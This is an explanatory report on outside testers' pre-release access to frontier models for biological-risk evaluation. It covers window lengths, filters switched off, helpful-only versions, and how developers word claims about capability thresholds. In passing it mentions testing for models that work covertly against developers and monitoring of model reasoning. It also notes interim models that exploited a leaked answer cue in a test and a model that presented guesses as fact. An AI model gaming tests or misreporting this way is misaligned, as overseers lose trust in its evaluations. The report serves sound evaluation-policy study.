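# Short pre-release access for outside testers of AI biological risk: how it is disclosed and what it proves

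## How does an outside group test an unreleased model for biological risk?

In pre-release testing for biological risk, an AI company (the developer) lets outsiders examine a new model, before the public can use it, for abilities that could help someone deliberately cause harm with biology. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the testers remote access for a limited period, called the access window. The testers work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, which may differ from the version customers later get. The system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its testing and safeguards, usually includes some account of the results.

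In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the work of the testing group SecureBio, Bryce Cai described models that match or beat human experts on many biology tests. He feared that such models could make rare expertise common, and that in the worst case a bad actor or a misaligned AI system could create a new pandemic. He said there is a lot of uncertainty about what the models can actually do, which is the reason for testing them.

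Outside access before release was rare in 2023 and 2024. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no special access for about a year afterwards. Google let a few outside groups work on a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Governments became involved in 2024. The US institute began its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 among the models that the British and American institutes tested before release.

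### Who tests what

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. They also wrote that the team wanted to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and test whether it increases anyone's capacity for harm.

The American government's tester has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls the latest change recent. The new wording matches an executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most documents from before the autumn of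 2026 use the older names.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for national security risks, including biological risks and cyberattacks. In May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its position had weakened by November, when AP reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the separate voluntary federal tests the White House finalised in August measure hacking ability.

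That British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which also covers several fields. Open Philanthropy noted that the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with one set of biology research questions, one set of cybersecurity exercises and METR's tasks for autonomous agents. Both belong to a ten-member network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which UK AISI hopes will make results from different testers easier to compare.

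METR mainly tests autonomy, meaning how far a model can carry out long technical work on its own. It has documented its access windows unusually well. Those records are good evidence of how developers treat outside testers in general, but they contain almost nothing about biology.

### From the offer to the published summary

A test begins when a developer offers a checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that its members choose when to bring in outside assessors, and how deep the assessment goes, according to what they think is most likely to produce a useful signal. A developer may also offer more than one checkpoint. SecureBio worked on two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described one of the Sol checkpoints as the representative launch candidate, meaning the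 one it expected to release.

The two sides then agree on the dates, the interface and which protections stay on. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The interface may be a chat window or a programmatic connection that lets a tester run thousands of questions automatically. One kind of protection is a system-level filter, a classifier separate from the model that blocks hazardous requests or answers. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's tests of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model without these filters still has the refusals it learned in training. To remove those too, the developer has to supply a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. SecureBio, which calls such a version "railfree", received one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

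Testers and developers differ on the terms of access. In its principles for model assessment, SecureBio asks for both a version as close as possible to the one customers will use and a version with neither filters nor safety training. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, under confidentiality agreements and strict access controls. Both positions are reasonable, since a model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it refuses any payment that depends on the result.

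During the access window, the testers run their prepared tests. They connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and takes it through each task, and they run each task many times because the model's answers vary. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Developers often know best how their models behave and can advise the testers. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio suggestions on eliciting GPT-5.6 Sol, while SecureBio kept control of the method. Scientists also question the model by hand. The working time, meaning the expert hours and machine runs the testers complete, can be much less than the calendar length of the window suggests.

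Outside testers share their findings with the developer before publishing them. SecureBio sends the company a draft report so that it can mark confidential business information for removal. Under SecureBio's rules, the company may not remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio also reports scores as summary statistics, so that nobody can train the next version on the specific tasks the model failed. The developer may still be adjusting the model and its filters at this stage, so the findings can lead to changes.

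The model then launches, sometimes in stages. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went first to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has seven sections on individual biology tests, followed by a short section each on SecureBio's and CAISI's biology evaluations. SecureBio also publishes its own report, partly to keep its findings from appearing out of context. Because CAISI is no longer publishing, readers have to rely largely on the developer's summary to learn what the American government found.

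### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring key. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Testers can run such a set in hours, repeat it, and compare the model's score with those of human specialists who answered the same questions. Cai acknowledged that this kind of test measures only one question and one answer at a time. A high score may also mean little for actual danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* points out that a would-be attacker may still lack materials, a laboratory or practical skill.

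An agentic benchmark comes closer to real work by giving the model tools and a job with many steps, such as programming a laboratory robot, designing a protein with specialised software, or rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The results are more informative, but they are also more sensitive to the harness and the settings. NTI gives the example of a tester who sets a model's reasoning effort to "high" when "max" is available and gets a different score for the same model.

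In expert probing, experienced laboratory scientists question the model about subjects they know well, follow up on odd answers, and judge, without a scoring key, how much a capable person could get out of it. One SecureBio tester asked GPT-5.5 to plan experiments for a then-unpublished study in the tester's field, and the plan largely matched what the researchers had done. A fixed question set would not have revealed this. But the results depend heavily on who does the testing, and another team would struggle to reproduce them.

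The fourth kind, an uplift trial, compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. It comes closest to addressing the question policymakers care about, but it is slow because it needs a control group and enough participants to detect a meaningful effect. SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol contain the other three kinds of evidence but no uplift trial. Methods for these trials are still unsettled. CAISSI released a draft guide on evaluating uplift only in November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, with comments open until 22 February.

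People use "uplift" more loosely than this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* credits the model with "meaningful expert uplift", based on the impression of staff who probed it by hand. Scale AI's research lead told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get, but Scale and CAISSI built a set of 600 chemistry questions. Either may be good evidence of what a model knows, but neither compares people who have the model with people who don't.

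### What the model can do, and what its safeguards stop

The most common confusion in this field is between whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards stop an ordinary user from reaching that capability. NTI stresses that a test of safeguards is evidence about those safeguards in the configuration the testers used, and that it cannot show that the underlying model lacks the capability.

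One task in the GPT-5.6 Sol test concerned the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused the task outright, but the railfree version of the same checkpoint set a new record on it. A tester with access only to the launch candidate would have reported a score of zero, which readers could have mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

Safeguard tests are therefore designed differently. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes SecureBio's test, which mixes prompts that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after the limited release, when the filters were back on. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran the same prompts on GPT-5.5 during the access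 window, with the filters off, and said it could draw no clear conclusion about the deployed product from the results.

Under developers' own policies, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, a company first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The company goes on to test whether the safeguards are good enough only if the model crosses that threshold.

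### Why a missed capability is the worse mistake

A test gives a false positive when it reports a danger that is not there. The developer then adds unnecessary filters and perhaps delays the launch, and biologists with legitimate questions get refusals. People notice these problems and complain, and the developer can loosen the filters later. A false negative occurs when the test misses a dangerous capability. Under a threshold policy, the developer may then never apply the stronger safeguards, and the first sign of the mistake may be someone misusing the model after its public release. The developer cannot withdraw the model if it has published the weights, the files needed to run it.

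A positive result is also easier to support than a negative one, because a tester who finds a capability has the transcript as evidence. A tester who finds nothing has to argue that the test would have caught the capability if it were there. The chance of that is the test's detection probability. NTI accepts a low score as grounds for ruling out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers elicited the system adequately. The developers' own forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

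NTI says that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk, and alarms are arguably easy to raise in this field. These are fair reasons to read high scores with caution, but they don't make low scores more trustworthy.

### Access by invitation

In the United States, none of these testers can demand access to a frontier model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework by September. The European Union's code of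 practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

A private group such as SecureBio has even less leverage. The developer owns the model, runs the servers and decides whether to invite the same testers next time. That probably sometimes makes testers hesitate to object to a short testing window or the lack of a helpful-only version, though a report would not show this. SecureBio responds by disclosing what access it had and saying publicly when it thinks that access was inadequate. This helps readers afterwards, but it does not give the testers more time.

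Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would examine models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers over 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to stand in for the government. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention any right for those organisations to access models themselves.

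## How many days do outside testers get?

Outside tests with a published length have mostly taken between three working days and three weeks. Only one of them, SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, was clearly about biological capability. Most of the others were METR's tests of autonomy, and a handful were tests by the British and American institutes for which the length was published but not the subject.

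*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, collects the public figures for models up to GPT-5.5. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. Chen spot-checked and corrected it, and he refers readers who need verified information to the original documents. His GPT-5.5 entry agrees with SecureBio's report. His other entries rest on quotations from system cards and testers' reports, and at least one attribution looks doubtful. Chen credits "Stein et al." with the sentence that the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same sentence appears in a footnote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic.

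The table's entries for later models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a METR report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The fifth column counts calendar days from the first day of access to the launch, where both dates are available. "Not checked" in the last row means that the table does not cover what the developers of those models disclosed.

| Model and launch | Tester | Field | Published dates or length | First access to launch | Source |
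|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | Not given | "A number of weeks" | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Individual experts | Not given | Early March to late June 2024 | About 2.5 months | Chen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | Autonomy | 28 August to 9 September | 15 days | Chen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | Autonomy | 3 to 9 September | 9 days | Chen |
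| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Autonomy | Most of the work in one week | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Autonomy | 7 days | Not given | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Autonomy | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Autonomy | Three weeks, from 10 July | 28 days | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Not given | Less than a week, from 22 September | 7 days | Chen; Charnock and colleagues |
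| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Autonomy | Two weeks, from 4 November | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Not given | 8 days, from 13 November | 11 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not given | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not given | 3 working days | Not given | Chen |
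| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not given | One week | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | **Biology** | 2 to 9 April | Under a month | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June (limited) and 9 July 2026 (general) | SecureBio | **Biology** | No dates in OpenAI's system card | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 family | Four private firms | Safeguards, **including biology** | More than a month, from 3 June | 23 or 36 days | OpenAI |
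| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Software tasks | No length in METR's report | Not given | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | **Biology** | No dates in OpenAI's system card | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Monitoring of the model's reasoning | "A limited amount of testing time" | Not given | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5; Gemini 4 Argon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |

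The table leaves out Microsoft's red team because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. That team spent several weeks on GPT-5 and drew on more than 70 experts.

These cases may not be typical, since Chen points out that many models went through outside testing for a length of time that nobody published. It is hard to say which way this skews the picture, because developers have a reason to publish only long windows, while testers want readers to know when a short window limited their work. METR, for instance, wrote that it had done its work on o3 "over only three weeks".

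### What a number of days can count

A published figure may count the days from first access to launch, the days the tester could use the model, the days people spent testing it, or the hours experts worked. These can differ widely for a single test. The time from first access to launch is usually the longest, and often the easiest to work out because launch dates are public.

METR published a timeline of its GPT-5 evaluation. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first had access. METR gave the length of its evaluation as three weeks, which fits the time from the first checkpoint to the preliminary results. It is unclear from public information whether METR kept its access until the release. If it did, it had the model for 20 weekdays before launch day, which is the minimum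 that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests.

The same dates show that OpenAI had six days to react between the preliminary results and the release. For o1-preview it had three days, from the end of METR's testing on 9 September 2024 to the launch on 12 September. A developer can adjust a filter or delay the launch in that time, but it probably can't retrain the model and have it tested again unless the testers raised their concerns earlier.

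Testers sometimes have less time to evaluate a model than the period between receiving it and its launch. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and had less than a week to evaluate it. Chen quotes Anthropic describing the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that to test, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

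For Claude Opus 4.5, the American institute had a one-week window that "included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The other days may have been spent on setup, automated runs and writing, or may have gone unused.

Testing periods are hard to compare when some are given in calendar days and others in working days. The UK institute's testing of Opus 4.5 began on Thursday 13 November 2025 and lasted eight days. Eight working days would have ended on 24 November, the day of the launch, so the figure very likely means calendar days, six of which were weekdays. For Opus 4.6, three months later, the published figure is three working days. The institute's time therefore fell by half in weekdays, from six to three, rather than by well over half, as a comparison of "8 days" with "3 days" would suggest.

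Even when the exact dates are known, the number of days depends on whether both the first and last day are counted. Chen reports six days for o1-preview, which is the difference between 3 and 9 September, but eight days for GPT-5.5, which counts both 2 April and 9 April. Counted the same way, the two windows differ by one day, not two. The next table counts both the first and the last day.

| Test | Dates | Calendar days | Weekdays |
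|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-mini | 28 August to 9 September 2024 | 13 | 9 |
| METR, o1-preview | 3 to 9 September 2024 | 7 | 5 |
| METR, GPT-5, up to preliminary results | 10 July to 1 August 2025 | 23 | 17 |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, up to preliminary findings | 4 to 14 November 2025 | 11 | 9 |
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 to 20 November 2025, if the eight days were calendar days | 8 | 6 |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 8 | 6 |

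METR said its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lasted two weeks, though it had preliminary findings after eleven days. It either kept testing after that or rounded up. A reader who has only the round number can be off by a few days, which matters when the whole window is a week or two.

### o3: fifteen days or three weeks

OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR gave the figure as three weeks. Chen lists both figures without choosing between them.

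The two quotations may describe the same period, but neither confirms it. Three weeks contain 15 weekdays, so OpenAI may have counted weekdays while METR counted calendar weeks. Or OpenAI may have meant 15 calendar days of access, and METR may have included time to prepare beforehand or analyze results afterward.

The difference between the two readings affects any comparison with later tests. On the first reading, METR had about as long to test o3 as it later had for GPT-5. On the second, it had roughly a week less for o3, so the GPT-5 test looks like a real improvement. Disclosing the first and last dates of access would have removed the doubt.

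### GPT-5.5: eight days, six weekdays, 22 hours

SecureBio published the dates of its access to GPT-5.5, which ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday. Six of those eight calendar days were weekdays, and two of the six were Good Friday and Easter Monday.

Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand, or about one working day each. That total excludes the automated benchmarks, which ran separately. A summary could therefore accurately describe the same test as "over a week of access", "six working days" or "three expert days of manual testing".

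The window also covered two checkpoints, and SecureBio ran its static benchmarks on the more recent one. If that checkpoint arrived partway through, as the second of a pair often does, SecureBio had less than eight days for those benchmarks. Apollo, for example, received its two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 two days apart. Testing time is usually counted from the first checkpoint a tester receives, but the most important results may come from the last.

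### When the launch itself has two dates

Staged releases also make it unclear which date counts as the release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and the system card accompanied general availability on 9 July. Four private firms had begun testing the safeguards on 3 June. OpenAI wrote that this testing lasted more than a month and that it dealt with all the findings before launch.

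The limited preview came only 23 days after the 3 June start, so "launch" here must mean the general release, which came 36 days after the start. Part of the testing therefore took place while selected organisations were already using the model. That is much less worrying than testing after a public release, but it means that "pre-launch" and "pre-release" windows can differ in length. GPT-4o is a more extreme case. Its outside experts worked from early March to late June 2024, continuing for about six weeks after the public launch on 13 May.

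The GPT-5.6 safeguard test lasted longer than any dated test by METR or SecureBio in the table, and it covered biology. But the four firms spent that month looking for ways around the model's protections. Readers can't infer from this how long SecureBio had to measure what the model could do in biology, and OpenAI gave no dates for that work.

OpenAI pointed out that these firms had worked with it over many launches, knew its rules, and did not have to start from scratch with each new model. Experience helps other testers too, since a team that arrives with finished tests and working software gets more out of a week than a newcomer does. This is a reason not to judge a window by its length alone, though experience helps less when a new model calls for a test nobody has built yet.

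### Are the windows getting shorter?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automated testing.

METR's access periods support only part of the newspaper's report. It had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which fits the report well. But it had two to three weeks with o3, which came out in the same month as the report, and about three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Other testers may have had less time with o3 than METR did.

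It is also unclear how much access each tester had during the earlier "months". Chen found that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but he found no statement of how long any of them could use the model. He inferred the figure of two and a half months before launch for GPT-4o from the overall dates, and OpenAI again did not state how long each person had access. Both exercises relied on individual experts trying out the model at various stages. An institute that runs a prepared set of tests on one checkpoint would probably need less time.

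OpenAI's reply is reasonable for automated tests. A fixed question set that once took a week to run and score may now take hours. Automation saves much less time when a virologist has to read an answer and think of a better question, and it can do little to speed up an experiment with human participants. So the efficiency argument is weakest for the biology tests that most resemble real use.

The fairest way to look for a trend is to follow one tester with one developer. METR had about a week with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3, three with GPT-5, and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time on Anthropic's models went from less than a week to eight days, then to three working days. Both series rise and then fall, but neither has enough points to establish a trend. Some of the variation may reflect how much each model changed from the last, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max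 was a smaller step than GPT-5.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks", though they acknowledged that some recent evaluations had allowed more time. That description fits the government institutes and SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, but METR had longer to test o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Biology has only one dated access window, which is too few to show a trend. OpenAI listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that SecureBio received, but gave no dates for either test. SecureBio's public summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test has no dates either, although SecureBio promises in its principles to disclose the access window in its reports. The dates may be in its full technical reports.

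METR's reporting shows a similar change. It published a timeline for GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it listed what OpenAI had provided, including the final checkpoint, a version without refusals and the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it produces before answering), but did not state how long it had any of this. On this evidence, outside testers in 2026 have had deeper access to OpenAI's models than before, but less is published about how long that access lasts.

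One sign suggests that time was tight for outside testing of GPT-6 Astra. In a post before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations to test the model, so at least some of that testing was still to come. The UK institute then examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It could not complete the work on multi-step tasks, and it reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Although this was not a biology test, and the system card gives no comparable statement from SecureBio, it shows that an experienced government team could run out of time when testing a model its developer considered unusually dangerous.

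### Longer access, for other subjects

OpenAI has since moved towards much longer engagements. On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI would let outsiders assess its models before they were finished, though the company named no partner and set no terms. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data.

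Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, but it had at most twelve days to test Opus 4.6 before the launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

The change is still large, and it removes one of the main causes of short testing windows, because a tester who joins during training does not have to fit all its work between the last checkpoint and the launch date. But the four assignments cover alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and the monitoring of models during training and internal use. None of them tests biological capability, and none went to SecureBio.

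## Which claims of absence do developers still make?

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their best models lack all dangerous biological capability. Both treat those models as able to help someone with modest training make a known weapon. They still deny that the models have a higher level of ability, which concerns novel weapons and people who are already skilled. A statement that testers "found no dangerous capability" therefore means little unless the reader knows which level it refers to.

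The change is recent. In June 2025, BGR quoted OpenAI as placing its o3 model below the lower of its two thresholds. A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that threshold. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because, according to the model's *System card* (2025), it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its policy was meant to guard against.

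### The thresholds in the companies' own words

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI described a Critical model as one that can "uplift an expert" in creating a new and highly dangerous kind of threat, or that can do all the engineering work by itself. In the GPT-5.6 card two months earlier, OpenAI had written "enable" instead of "uplift". Read literally, the new wording sets a lower bar, since a model can uplift an expert by helping with work the expert could have done without it.

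Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, defines the company's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

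OpenAI's higher threshold concerns what an expert gains from the model, while Anthropic's concerns whether the model can replace the rarest kind of expert. A model could therefore plausibly cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

Anthropic's definition used to be closer to OpenAI's. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version described assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but the change matters because a model can assist such a team without replacing a world-leading specialist. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, yet placed the model below CB-2, a decision that would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

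The table also includes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI supplies only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and refuses fewer questions.

| Model | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | High, as a precaution | Need not be treated as Critical | OpenAI |
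| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Not CB-2 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Does not cross CB-2 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, as a precaution | Need not be treated as Critical | OpenAI |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, October 2026 | High | Rated one level below Critical | Infobae |

Developers now treat even smaller models as reaching the lower capability thresholds. GPT-5.6 was the first family in which OpenAI rated the cheaper models High in any category. Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but it assumed that the model's successor, Sonnet 5.5, had CB-1 capabilities.

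### "Ruled out", "could not rule out" and "treated as"

A developer that rules out a capability is claiming that the model does not have it. "Could not rule out" means only that the tests did not show that the capability was absent. "Treated as reached" describes a decision about safeguards, which a developer can make even if it doubts that the model has the capability.

OpenAI has used stronger words for hacking than for biology. In the GPT-5.6 card, it described a "rule out" of Critical cyber capability because Sol failed to produce working exploits of critical severity in long runs. For biology, it concluded only that none of the three models needed to be treated as Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and in September it decided the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch gives the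 cyber rating but not the biology rating, which is in the full system card.

Anthropic's wording on CB-1 varies within the Mythos 5.1 card. In the executive summary, Anthropic judged that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. Further on, it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that the test results support the view that this one "may" cross it. The more cautious wording is closer to the evidence. Anthropic was firmer in judging that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

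Developers have a good reason to concede the lower threshold only as a precaution. The models do well on written laboratory questions, but in a 2025 laboratory trial, models often gave novices incorrect advice, according to a SecureBio and RAND analysis described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Today's models may well do better. OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies could still change its High rating.

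### Two routes to the same denial

OpenAI relied on four automated tests of biological design and prediction for Astra, which scored below the threshold on all of them. Three of the tests were new and used unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model on those three, so trained refusals probably don't explain the low scores. It acknowledged that the thresholds were difficult to set. It based those for the new tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case.

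Anthropic reasoned in almost the opposite way. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the first benchmark of "notable capability" on both automated tests that Anthropic links to CB-2. Anthropic based its claim that the model had not reached CB-2 on what people found when they worked with it. The model rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses. Biologists rated how much it helped at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert gave it a 4, which stands for the insight of a world-leading specialist.

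The companies also set different thresholds. Both use a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which the AI predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble. Anthropic considers a result notable if it beats a simple application of a public protein model. OpenAI set its threshold at about twice that public model's score. The two versions of the test also give the AI different data, so the results can't be compared directly. But a model that OpenAI reports as "below threshold" could be similar in ability to one whose result Anthropic calls "notable".

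Some of Anthropic's own evidence points the other way. In one exercise, biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. Those two scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. That is close to what CB-2 describes, although this was a defensive plan on paper and the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed.

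Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 also depends on its earlier verdict on Mythos 5. It reasoned that Mythos 5.1 had improved only modestly and had kept the weaknesses that held Mythos 5 below CB-2. If the earlier verdict was wrong, the later one probably is too. Most of the experts also used an earlier helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are more pronounced. Anthropic said that this modestly reduces its confidence.

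### Why outsiders struggle to test the higher thresholds

Questions about known laboratory work are fairly easy to write because an expert already knows the answers, but a question about novel work has no known answer until someone does the experiment. OpenAI had to find collaborators with unpublished results. A tester who learns of a new model shortly before its launch can't produce such results in time, so the tester must have them ready and keep them out of every later model's training data.

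OpenAI's two retired tests had other flaws. In one, the answer key was a computer model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the AI had copied that model's mistakes. In the other, the name of a setting revealed how many correct answers each problem had, and some interim versions of the AI detected this.

Even a sound test covers only a harmless substitute for part of the real problem, because nobody can responsibly ask a model for a new pathogen and then build it to see if it works. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests are less relevant to threats than the problems they stand in for. It argued, reasonably, that a model that does badly on a narrow prediction task may also do badly on open-ended design. This argument is weaker for a skilled team, which could use specialised software for that step and the model for something else.

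The higher thresholds are also hard to test because judging whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist requires access to such specialists, and there are few of them. Anthropic had only three chemistry experts rate Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

Cyber capability is easier to judge than biological capability because an exploit either works or doesn't. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio argues that biology is unlikely to have such a clear threshold, because a user still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. SecureBio expects models to become more helpful gradually.

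### What outside testers contributed

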